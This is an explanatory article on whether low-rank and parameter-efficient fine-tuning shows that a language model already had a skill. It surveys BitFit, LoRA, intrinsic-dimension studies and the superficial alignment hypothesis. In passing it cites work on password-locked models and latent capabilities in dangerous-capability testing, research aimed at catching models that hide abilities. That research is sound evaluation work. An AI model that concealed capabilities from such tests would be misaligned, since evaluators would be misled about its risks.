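# Low-rank and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as a test of whether a model already had a skill

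## What the test claims

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a language model further while changing only a small set of its parameters. Engineers adopted it to save memory and storage, and researchers have since also used it as evidence about the model itself. When training a tiny part of a model works about as well as training all of it, many of them conclude that the model already had the skill and that training only brought it out.

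### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters. Most of these are weights, numbers that multiply the signals passing between the network's layers. Large models have billions of parameters. In pretraining, developers start with random parameters and adjust them on an enormous body of raw text until the network predicts the next token well. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

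Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on chosen material. In full fine-tuning, every parameter may change. In restricted fine-tuning, the engineer freezes most or all of the original parameters, which the network still uses but training doesn't change, and trains only a small set of numbers. These may be a few of the model's own parameters or an adapter, which is a set of new numbers added to the frozen network. The best-known adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix.

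The training signal also has two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies example answers, and each training step raises the probability the model assigns to each token of an example, given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely.

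RL and SFT differ greatly in how much the model has to store. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that if a model writes *k* answers to a prompt and each is marked simply right or wrong, the rewards carry at most *k* bits. SFT trains the model to fit the whole of each example answer, including wording that doesn't affect whether it is correct. Morris and colleagues offer this difference as a hypothesis for why RL works with much smaller updates. With 13 trained parameters, RL raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. SFT with the same 13 parameters raised it to 83%. A claim that a given number of parameters was enough is therefore incomplete without the training method.

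### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation is training or prompting that brings out a skill the model already had. For example, a base model trained on thousands of arithmetic worksheets may be able to add but still respond to "What is 17 + 25?" with another question, because that is how worksheets continue. Since the model can already add, a few dozen examples of questions followed by answers are enough to get it to answer. Teaching is training that supplies a skill or fact the model lacked. If an election took place after the developers gathered the pretraining text, no prompt will reliably produce the winner's name, so training has to supply it.

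Bringing out a skill the model already had and teaching it a new one can look alike. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that both can start from the same score before training, and both can produce rising accuracy as data grows. An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) illustrates how little a starting score can reveal. One saved version of the open model OLMo-2, from late in pretraining, solved 2.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. RL with correct rewards then raised its score by 79.5 points on average. A much earlier version, saved after 34 billion tokens of pretraining instead of 3,896 billion, gained 0.4 points from the same training. Pretraining between those two points made the difference, but the gain alone does not show whether the model had learned the arithmetic itself or only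 most of what arithmetic needs.

Whether a skill is latent or needs teaching matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities. Donoway and colleagues observe that someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill with little data and computing power, while teaching a new skill presents a higher and more predictable barrier. Prompting alone often misses what a model can do, so *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* studies fine-tuning as a more robust way to find out. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have sometimes drawn latent abilities out of models long after release. But a high score after fine-tuning on a dangerous task may overstate what the model could do beforehand, because the training may have taught it the task.

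### The inference, step by step

In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) asked whether fine-tuning teaches a model new capabilities or exposes capabilities from pretraining. They trained only the bias terms (constants added inside each layer) and a final classification layer of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. The biases make up 0.09% of the parameters in the smaller BERT. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, was 82.4, compared with 82.3 for full fine-tuning. The researchers took this as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly exposes capabilities from pretraining.

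Written out in full, the inference has three steps:

1. Restricted fine-tuning reaches about the same score as full fine-tuning.
2. The restricted update could not have carried the skill.
3. So the skill was already in the model.

Step 1 is a measurement. Step 3 follows from step 2, since a skill that the small change could not contain must already have been in the model. The argument therefore depends on step 2, which usually goes unstated. Without it, the result shows only that a small change to this network is enough to produce the score. That would happen if the change activated a skill the network already had, or if the task were simple enough for the change itself to encode.

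In the BERT experiment, it is easy to miss the assumption that training only the biases limits what the model can learn. The smaller BERT has roughly 110 million parameters, of which about 100,000 are biases. RTE, one of the GLUE tasks, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its training set has about 2,500 examples, each with a yes-or-no label, so the labels hold at most 2,500 bits. The biases can store many times that much, so their small number did not really limit what BERT could learn from the RTE labels. There may still be a good case that BERT already knew most of what it needed, because 2,500 bits are far too few to teach English. But that case depends on the amount of data, and it would be just as strong if every parameter had been trained.

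### Gap recovered

A match is rarely exact, so researchers need a way to say how close it came. The usual measure is the share of the improvement that the restricted run achieves:

gap recovered = (restricted score − untuned score) / (full fine-tuning score − untuned score)

The form comes from work on supervising strong models with weak ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits Burns and colleagues (2023) with "performance gap recovered", which uses the weak supervisor's score where this test uses the untuned score. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* applies the idea to the number of trained parameters.

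For example, Morris and colleagues report average scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six mathematics benchmarks. The untuned model scores 40.3. Training 196 parameters raises the score to 53.2, and full fine-tuning raises it to 55.2. Training 196 parameters therefore achieves 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning (12.9 of 14.9 points).

The ratio is unreliable when the gap between the untuned model and full fine-tuning depends heavily on which baseline score is used. On GSM8K alone, the same table lists 88.2 for the untuned model, 92.2 with 196 parameters and 91.7 for full fine-tuning, so the 196 parameters recover 114% of a 3.5-point gap. In the same paper's other experiment, the untuned model scores 76% on GSM8K, a difference of about twelve points in the baseline. A careful report therefore gives all three scores along with the ratio.

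A low figure also doesn't prove that the model lacked the skill. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that training only BERT's biases recovered the whole gap between full fine-tuning and a frozen model with only its classification layer trained. When they trained the same number of randomly chosen parameters in the same model, the average score rose from the frozen model's 62.1 to 78.5, which recovered only 81% of the gap. A shortfall may therefore only mean that the experimenter chose an unsuitable set of parameters.

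### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known claim defended in this way is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without RL. In a human comparison over 300 prompts, judges found its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The model also beat one of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

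Zhou and colleagues limited the number of training examples rather than the number of trainable parameters, but their argument has the same form. They reasoned that if the superficial alignment hypothesis was true, a small set of examples should be enough, found that it was, and counted this as strong support. But a small set would also have been enough if the judges mostly rewarded things that are quick to learn, such as tone and layout. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) makes this objection because the early experiments mainly tested chat-style answers and largely left out reasoning and new knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) calls the existing support informal and indirect. That study tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment and found that it was a large part, especially for safety and detoxification,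 but not all of it.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute part of the disagreement over the hypothesis to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They group the supporting evidence into results that use little data, results that train few parameters and results that use only prompts. They then describe all three with a single measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model.

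### Reweighting or extending what is within reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask whether a base model can produce a behaviour in practice, with finite sampling, search and training. Asking whether it could possibly produce the behaviour is no use, because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero. They call the set of behaviours the model can produce in practice its "accessible support". Training that reweights behaviours inside this set is elicitation, while training that changes the set is "creation", their nearest equivalent to teaching.

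The argument borrows its form from physics, where free energy sets a system's energy against its entropy. RL for language models often maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The distribution that does best under this objective is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

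Here p₀ is the base model's probability of answer y to prompt x, R is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Because this kind of training multiplies the base model's probabilities, an answer that starts at exactly zero stays at zero, but a rare answer can still overtake a common one. Suppose the right answer is a thousand times less likely than the usual wrong one, a difference of about 6.9 in natural logarithms. If its reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.1, the formula adds 10 to its log probability relative to the wrong answer, making it about 22 times likelier than the wrong one. The benchmark score would rise sharply, although the base model could already have produced the right answer given a few thousand tries.

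Li and Liu fit SFT into the same scheme by treating the example answers as the signal for reweighting. The scheme breaks down when the examples contain behaviour that the base model cannot produce, and Li and Liu use this point as the boundary between elicitation and creation. Elicitation covers behaviours that the model already shows reliably and others that appear only when it is sampled many times. Tasks that need a long run of unlikely intermediate steps are closer to the boundary. Reaching them takes search, tools or rewards for partial progress, which change how the model generates its attempts. Training has to add new information to produce behaviours beyond the boundary.

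Accessible support has no single agreed estimator, as Li and Liu acknowledge, and it grows or shrinks with the budget. A further difficulty for restricted fine-tuning is that the formula doesn't count trained parameters. A small adapter may shift a model's answers far more than full fine-tuning under a heavy penalty. An argument that a skill was already within reach because few parameters were trained therefore still has to establish step 2.

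The use of RL does not by itself show that the model already had the skill. In a controlled sequence-generation setting, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that RL with sparse rewards stayed within the base model's limits, while a dense and accurate reward taught behaviours to which the base model gave near-zero probability. Results on full-scale models are also mixed. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) lists studies in which RL mostly reweighted solutions the base model could already reach, and others in which prolonged training or training on multi-step tasks went beyond them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that whether RL adds new skills may depend on the state of the base model before training.

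### What a sound test needs

Step 1 needs a fair comparison, since a restricted run can match full fine-tuning simply because the full run went badly. The size of the update changes the effective learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), so Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each update size. But for the six-benchmark average worked out above, they took the untuned and full fine-tuning scores from another team's paper. The result also depends on the amount of data. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that bias-only training did better than full fine-tuning on small subsets and worse on larger ones.

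Step 2 requires measuring information in bits. Morris and colleagues put a rank-one LoRA, the smallest ordinary kind, at about 3 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which is 6 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs of 151 kilobytes could bring a pretrained model to strong performance on some of their tasks, and the rank-one adapter could hold about forty programs of that size. Its storage size is only an upper limit on the information it gains in training, which may be much smaller, but any argument that relies on the adapter being small has to start from that size.

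Researchers should also run the same restricted training on an untrained network with the same shape and random weights. If that network does well too, pretraining cannot be the explanation. An untrained network could do well. Ben-Zaken and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Frankle and colleagues, in which image-recognition networks with random weights reached reasonable accuracy when only their normalisation layers were trained.

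Finally, researchers should train the adapter on an arbitrary task that the pretrained model cannot have seen before. Random labels are enough for measuring how much the adapter can store, since, as Donoway and colleagues show, they contain almost nothing that generalizes to new examples. An invented rule that does generalize is a stronger control. If the adapter learns such a rule as readily as it learned the skill in question, it could have learned the skill from scratch too. Such a rule is hard to design because it should be as complex as the skill, and nobody knows exactly how complex the skill is.

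## Finding the smallest subspace in which fine-tuning works

Training only the biases restricts fine-tuning to parameters that an engineer picked, so the result partly reflects that choice. Researchers can avoid that choice by training in a random subspace of the network's parameters. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that must be trained in such a subspace to reach a set level of performance. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure for networks trained from scratch. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) then applied it to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They found that a few hundred coordinates could be enough, which helped motivate LoRA.

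### How the measurement works

Li and colleagues explain intrinsic dimension using a made-up problem with 1,000 parameters. The first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These are ten conditions, so from any solution the parameters can move in 990 independent directions and still satisfy all of them. The intrinsic dimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions, here 1,000 − 990 = 10.

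Nobody can calculate the dimension of the solution set for a real network, so researchers estimate it by training inside random slices of the parameter space:

1. Freeze the starting parameters θ₀, which may be random or pretrained. Call their number D.
2. Choose a small number d and draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns. P stays fixed from then on.
3. Set the network's parameters to θ = θ₀ + Pθ_d and train only the d numbers in θ_d. They start at zero, so training begins exactly at θ₀.
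4. Repeat with larger values of d until the score reaches 90% of the score from training all D parameters. The smallest d that does so is called d90.

Changing one coordinate changes every parameter in the network, in random proportions that P sets before training. In the made-up problem, a random subspace with fewer than ten dimensions almost surely contains none of the solutions, and training first succeeded at d = 10.

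Li and colleagues also tried requiring 100% of the full score, but the measured dimension then varied widely. It came close to D when the fully trained network was very well tuned, and dropped sharply when restricting training to a subspace happened to improve the score slightly. They settled on 90% as a compromise between good solutions and a stable measurement.

Storing the matrix P is impractical for large models. For RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT with about 355 million parameters, a P with 1,000 columns would take up 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues instead used the Fastfood transform, which replaces P with a product of random sign flips, a random shuffle, random rescaling and two passes through a Hadamard matrix. A Hadamard matrix is a fixed pattern of plus and minus ones that a fast algorithm can apply without storing it. A computer can regenerate all the random parts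 from one seed.

They also introduced a layer-aware version. For a network with m layers, it uses m of the d coordinates as scale factors, one per layer, so that training can put more of the update into the layers that matter for the task.

"Intrinsic dimension" has a second meaning in machine learning. *Less is More* (2025) uses it to describe the geometry of a model's internal representations of text.

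### Networks trained from scratch

Li and colleagues began with MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. A fully connected network with 199,210 parameters had a d90 of about 750. LeNet, a convolutional network (one that detects the same local patterns all over an image), had a d90 of 290. Across twenty fully connected networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33.

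Other tasks gave very different figures. Balancing a simulated pole took 4 coordinates, making a simulated humanoid walk took 700, and playing the video game Pong from the screen image took about 6,000. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the experiments established only that d90 was above 500,000.

All these networks started from random weights. The MNIST network could not recognise digits before training, yet training 750 coordinates was enough for it to learn. A low d90 by itself is therefore not evidence that a network already had a skill.

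Two further experiments show what affects d90. When Li and colleagues applied one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, d90 stayed at 750 for the fully connected network but rose from 290 to 1,400 for LeNet. LeNet's design relies on neighbouring pixels being related, so the architecture had been supplying part of the solution for the unshuffled images. When they instead shuffled the labels, so that the fully connected network had to memorise 50,000 arbitrary answers, its d90 rose from 750 to 190,000, or 3.8 trained numbers per label. So d90 distinguishes learning a simple rule from memorising a long list of exceptions, at least for one network and one set of images.

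### Pretrained language models

Aghajanyan and colleagues took θ₀ from pretrained models and measured d90 on two tasks from GLUE. In MRPC, the task is to judge whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. QQP is the same task with pairs of questions from the website Quora and about 363,000 training examples. For each model and dataset, they did 100 training runs with d between 10 and 10,000, and tried four learning rates for each run. They included the new classification layer in the random subspace, so they trained exactly d numbers.

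| Model | MRPC, layer-aware | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-aware | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

To find out why d90 was low, they pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps, saved it every 10,000 steps and measured d90 for six datasets at each checkpoint. d90 fell steadily, although pretraining never used those datasets. Easier tasks had lower values at every stage. For example, classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews took fewer coordinates than ANLI, a collection of inference problems that people wrote to defeat language models.

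They also measured d90 on MRPC for a wide range of published models, including BART, T5 and XLNet, and found that larger models generally needed fewer coordinates. These models differ in training method as well as size, and the researchers lacked the resources to pretrain one design at many sizes, which would have been a cleaner test. Still, size made almost no difference to the number of coordinates needed by the networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch, which suggests that any benefit of size comes through pretraining.

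Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d as the length of the shortest description of a task for someone who already has the pretrained model. That person could reconstruct an MRPC classifier from just 207 numbers and a random seed, which take up less than a kilobyte. On this view, pretraining builds something like a compression scheme for language tasks, and a better model makes the descriptions shorter.

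They support this with a bound on generalization. For a model trained on m examples in a random subspace of dimension d, the error on new examples exceeds the training error by at most a constant times √(d/m), regardless of the size of the whole model. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, √(207/3,700) is about 0.24 before constant factors, so the bound is loose there. It also doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) derives similar bounds for networks that learn several tasks together.

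### What 90% of the score is worth

The d90 threshold is 90% of the full fine-tuning score, while gap recovered counts only the improvement over a starting score. Aghajanyan and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches 85% accuracy with full fine-tuning, which puts the threshold at 76.5%. Converting that threshold into gap recovered requires choosing a starting score. The accuracy of a classifier that always gives the more common answer is a fairer choice than the untuned model's accuracy, which is accidental because the classification layer starts with random weights.

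On MRPC that floor is high. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, report that 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, and *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) gives 68.4% for the 408 pairs of the development set. If F is the full fine-tuning score and c is the share of the more common answer, then

gap recovered at d90 = (0.9F − c) / (F − c)

For the 85% model, this is (76.5 − 68.4) / (85 − 68.4), or 49%. At the threshold, the model gets about 33 more of the 408 pairs right than it would by calling every pair a paraphrase. The table repeats the calculation for other scores. The QQP row uses a baseline of 63%, the share of pairs in the GLUE data that are not duplicates, and the 91.5% accuracy that *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) reports for a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa.

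| Task | Most common answer | Full score | d90 threshold | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 68.4% | 80% | 72.0% | 31% |
| MRPC | 68.4% | 85% | 76.5% | 49% |
| MRPC | 68.4% | 90% | 81.0% | 58% |
| QQP | 63% | 91.5% | 82.4% | 68% |
| MNIST | about 10% | 100% | 90% | 89% |

If full fine-tuning scores between 85% and 90% on MRPC, the 207 coordinates that reach 90% of that score achieve about half to three-fifths of what full fine-tuning adds. For a model whose full score is 90%, recovering 90% of that improvement would take a score of 87.8%, which is nearly 98% of the full score. That is close to the range in which Li and colleagues found the measurement unstable and sometimes very high. Matching full fine-tuning could therefore take many more than 207 coordinates. Comparing d90 between tasks with different floors, such as MRPC and MNIST, also makes little sense.

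### How far the pretraining curve supports the reading

Aghajanyan and colleagues based each checkpoint's threshold on its own full fine-tuning score, so an early checkpoint has an easier target. On MRPC, a checkpoint that reaches only 75% with full fine-tuning would have a threshold of 67.5%, which it could pass by giving the same answer every time.

This problem makes the fall in d90 more convincing. Checkpoints with lower d90 also tended to score higher, so the later ones had to recover a larger share of a larger gap and still needed fewer coordinates. But the values along the curve refer to different levels of skill, so the curve can't show when the model became able to judge paraphrases at any particular level. Showing that would require using the same target score for every checkpoint.

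A second limitation is that d90 is only an upper bound. A successful run with 207 coordinates shows that 207 are enough, but a failed run doesn't show that more are needed, because training may have missed a solution in that slice or a better-chosen slice of the same size may work. Aghajanyan and colleagues think the true values are probably much lower than theirs. The choice of slice can matter a lot. In the table of d90 values, adding one scale factor per layer cut d90 for BERT-Large on MRPC from 2,493 to 1,037. In small synthetic experiments, *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) found that networks often needed fewer trained parameters to reach low loss when the data determined which ones to keep than when they trained in a random subspace. It also points out that the measured value can depend on the learning rate. A difference in d90 between two models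 may therefore partly reflect how easy they are to train in random slices.

As with BERT's biases on RTE, the 207 numbers can store more information than the training labels contain. At 32 bits each, they hold 6,624 bits, while MRPC has about 3,700 yes-or-no labels. The fall in the number of dimensions needed during pretraining is better evidence than the low value itself that pretraining supplied much of what these tasks need, because the architecture stayed the same. It is still unclear whether the model could already judge paraphrases or had only learned enough English to pick up the task quickly.

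### Why a small random slice can work

Fine-tuning works in random subspaces because the set of good solutions is enormous, as in the problem with 990 free directions. A low d90 therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning happens in one special subspace with a few hundred dimensions, though people sometimes read it that way. For example, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) argues that training 8,192 individual weights of OLMo-1B, a model with 1.28 billion parameters, must work poorly because those weights cover only 0.00064% of the fine-tuning subspace. But a random subspace with 8,192 dimensions would on average cover the same share of any fixed subspace, and a much smaller random subspace worked for RoBERTa-Large. The same paper attributes the d90 of roughly 200 for MRPC to RoBERTa-Base, whose value in the original table is 896, so quoted values of d90 are worth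 checking against the source.

Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, work out what determines the necessary dimension. Near a good solution θ*, they approximate the extra loss as

½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a few stiff directions, a small error raises the loss a lot. In the many flat directions, errors cost almost nothing. A random slice only has to correct the errors in the stiff directions. In a synthetic problem with 4,096 parameters and 128 stiff directions, half of the random slices succeeded at about 115 dimensions.

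The necessary dimension also depends on the direction from the starting point to the solution. When Cheng and colleagues rotated that direction while keeping the distance and curvature the same, the dimension changed by a factor of up to 37. A pretrained model may thus have a low d90 because pretraining has already corrected most of the errors in the stiff directions. That would fit the compression reading, but the evidence from language models is limited. The study tested only one, bert-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters and was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

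### The measure on current models

Recent work on large models mostly replaces the random projection of all parameters with LoRA, which is easier to train. *Uni-LoRA* (2025) combines the two by applying a fixed random projection to LoRA's parameters, so that each parameter copies one entry of a short trained vector. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that adding one constant vector per layer matched LoRA on 18 language models, which they offer as an explanation for why such small updates are enough.

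In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured intrinsic dimension for Gemma-3 base models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the GSM8K math problems. They varied the LoRA's rank and which matrices it adapted, and recorded the smallest number of trained parameters that reached a target accuracy on the training problems. The target was the same for every format of example answer (63.0% for the 4B model). Using the same target avoids the moving threshold of the pretraining curve, though some of the correct answers on training problems may be memorised.

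The number of trained parameters needed depended heavily on the format of the answers. The 4B model reached the target with 1.49 million when solutions were written as short programs that were then run, and with 3.92 million when they were brief written explanations. With answers alone, it needed 5,246 million, which is more than the model has, because a full-rank LoRA uses two matrices for every one it adapts. Formats with lower intrinsic dimension also tended to give higher accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across 14 formats.

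A model that already has a skill can still show a high intrinsic dimension if the training data is poor. With the same model and math problems, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of about 3,500. This was partly because giving a bare answer is a harder task, since the model can't write out intermediate steps. But the quality of the examples also mattered. When half of the brief explanations led to wrong answers, the intrinsic dimension rose from 3.92 million to 2,730 million.

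The effect of model size was less clear than in 2020. Prasad and colleagues conclude that larger models compress effective reasoning better. With unrestricted explanations from a larger Gemma model, the 4B model needed fewer parameters than the 1B model (2.05 million versus 7.34 million), but with brief explanations it needed more (3.92 million versus 1.03 million). The two sizes also had different targets, since the 1B model only had to reach 24.3%.

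Instead of training coordinates, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of noisy copies that did better on a given task grew with model size. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, they then picked the 50 best copies and combined their answers by vote, which mostly matched or beat standard RL methods for the same amount of training computation. In one experiment they drew 5,000 copies, and choosing 50 of those conveys at most about 400 bits about the task, far less than 207 trained numbers can hold. Gan and Isola acknowledge that some of the gain came from better formatting.

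They interpret the result as showing that large pretrained models have many task experts close by in weight space. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and found a simpler explanation, that varied answers, selection and voting were enough to produce them. Without changing the weights, they added a random bias to the model's output scores, which did as well or better on most of the reasoning tasks. This weakens the comparison with d90, which concerns weight space, but it strengthens the case that the models could already solve many of the problems.

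## Low-rank adapters, rank one and randomly chosen parameters

Random subspaces of all the parameters are awkward to use in a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (*LoRA*, 2021) kept the idea that fine-tuning needs only a small change, but limited how each weight matrix could change separately. They guessed that the change to each matrix has a low rank, meaning it acts in only a few independent directions. Later studies have trained only rank-one changes, or only a few randomly chosen parameters.

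### The update and its size

A weight matrix W with d rows and k columns turns k input signals, x, into d output signals, Wx. Full fine-tuning can add any matrix of the same shape to W, so it trains d × k numbers. LoRA keeps W frozen and allows only changes of the form

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W but a rank of at most r. Every matrix of that shape with rank r or less can be written as such a product, so LoRA can make any change of rank r or less to W by training r(d + k) numbers. If r equals the smaller of d and k, LoRA can change W in any way that full fine-tuning can.

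The matrix A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the pretrained one before training. The constant α scales the update, and dividing it by r reduces the need to retune the learning rate when the rank changes. With α = 8, the factor α/r is 8 at rank 1 and 1/8 at rank 64. The factor doesn't affect which changes are possible, because larger entries in B can make up for a smaller factor, but it affects how quickly training reaches them.

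The largest model Hu and colleagues adapted was GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. The attention part of each layer carries information between tokens, using four square matrices with 12,288 rows and columns. The query and key matrices determine which tokens each token draws on, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix maps the result back into the layer's main signal. Hu and colleagues mostly adapted the 192 query and value matrices, which gives 192 × 2 × 12,288 × r trained parameters at rank r.

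| | Rank 1 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters per matrix | 24,576 | 1,572,864 |
| Trained parameters in all 192 matrices | 4,718,592 | 301,989,888 |
| Share of GPT-3's parameters | 0.0027% | 0.17% |
| Storage at 16 bits per parameter | 9.4 MB | 604 MB |

### What a rank-one change does

At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. The adapted matrix then gives

W′x = Wx + α (a · x) b

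The dot product a · x is one number, which measures how far the input x points along a. The adapter uses only this number from the input and can only add multiples of b to the output. Suppose α is 1, a is (1, −1, 0) and b is (0, 0, 5). For the input (3, 1, 2), the dot product is 2, so the adapter adds (0, 0, 10) to the output. For (1, 1, 7), the dot product is 0, so the adapter adds nothing. Because the first two entries of b are 0, the adapter can't change the first two entries of the output for any input.

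Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, describe a rank-one adapter as a steering vector multiplied by a number. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's internal signals to change its behaviour. The adapter's number depends on the input, so it can be large for some tokens and zero for others. A rank-64 adapter adds up 64 such vectors, each multiplied by its own number.

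The limit of one direction applies to each matrix separately. Rank-one adapters on 192 matrices respond to 192 different directions, and later adapters receive signals that earlier ones and the network's nonlinear operations have already changed. Their combined effect on the model's answers can therefore be much more complicated than a single rank-one change. Rank alone is also a poor measure of an update's size, which depends on the number of adapted matrices too.

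### The first low-rank evidence

Hu and colleagues tested different ranks on two tasks. In WikiSQL, the model turns a question about a table into a database query. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in percent.

| Adapted matrices | WikiSQL, rank 1 | WikiSQL, rank 64 | MultiNLI, rank 1 | MultiNLI, rank 64 |
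|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 68.8 | 70.0 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Query and value | 73.4 | 73.5 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| All four | 74.1 | 73.9 | 91.2 | 91.4 |

Full fine-tuning scored 73.8 on WikiSQL and 89.5 on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI score is nearly two points below the adapter's, which suggests that the full run could have done better, since full fine-tuning can make every change that an adapter can. The choice of matrices mattered more than the rank. With about 18 million trained parameters in both cases, rank 8 on the query matrices alone scored 70.4 on WikiSQL, while rank 4 on the query and value matrices scored 73.7.

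To see why rank one was enough, Hu and colleagues compared the directions that adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 had learned in one layer. The most important direction overlapped substantially between the two adapters, but the others mostly didn't, and the researchers suspected that these were largely noise from training.

Hu and colleagues also compared the adapter with the pretrained matrix it modified. At rank 4, the change to one query matrix had a size of 6.91. The pretrained matrix had a total size of 61.95, but only 0.32 along the adapter's directions and 0.02 along random directions. They concluded that the adapter strengthens, by a factor of about 21.5 (6.91 divided by 0.32), features that the model had learned in pretraining but not emphasised.

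This is an early version of the elicitation argument, and the measurements only partly support it. The pretrained matrix was sixteen times larger along the adapter's directions than along random ones, so the adapter built on something already there. But if the adapter's contribution is 21 times the pretrained matrix's, the adapter supplies nearly all of the signal along those directions. The same numbers could come from strengthening a weak feature or from building a new one where the matrix had little effect. At rank 64, the adapter's contribution was only about 1.9 times the matrix's.

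The rank-one adapter on the query and value matrices also had more trained numbers than training examples, about 84 for each of WikiSQL's 56,355 examples. Hu and colleagues varied the rank, the matrices and the random seed, but they didn't train adapters on an untrained network or an invented task. They did expect low ranks to fail on some tasks, and wrote that retraining the whole model could certainly do better than a small rank if the new task were in a language that pretraining had not covered.

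### Ten parameters or ten thousand

An experimenter can make an update even smaller than a rank-one adapter by training a few individual parameters and freezing the rest. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap to full fine-tuning. With thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, the figure rose to 95%. As with random subspaces, the result doesn't depend on an engineer's choice of parameters.

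A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters n and the gap recovered. If the horizontal axis is the logarithm of n, such a curve has the form

gap recovered = 1 / (1 + (n₀/n)ˢ)

where n₀ is the number of parameters that recovers half the gap and s sets the steepness. For illustration, a curve that passes 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 would pass 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. Each tenfold increase therefore adds less once the curve has passed its midpoint.

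The same pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model families and sizes, and for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. The researchers interpret each trained parameter as a way to encode access to knowledge the model already has. They suggest the number of parameters needed could help distinguish elicitation from teaching.

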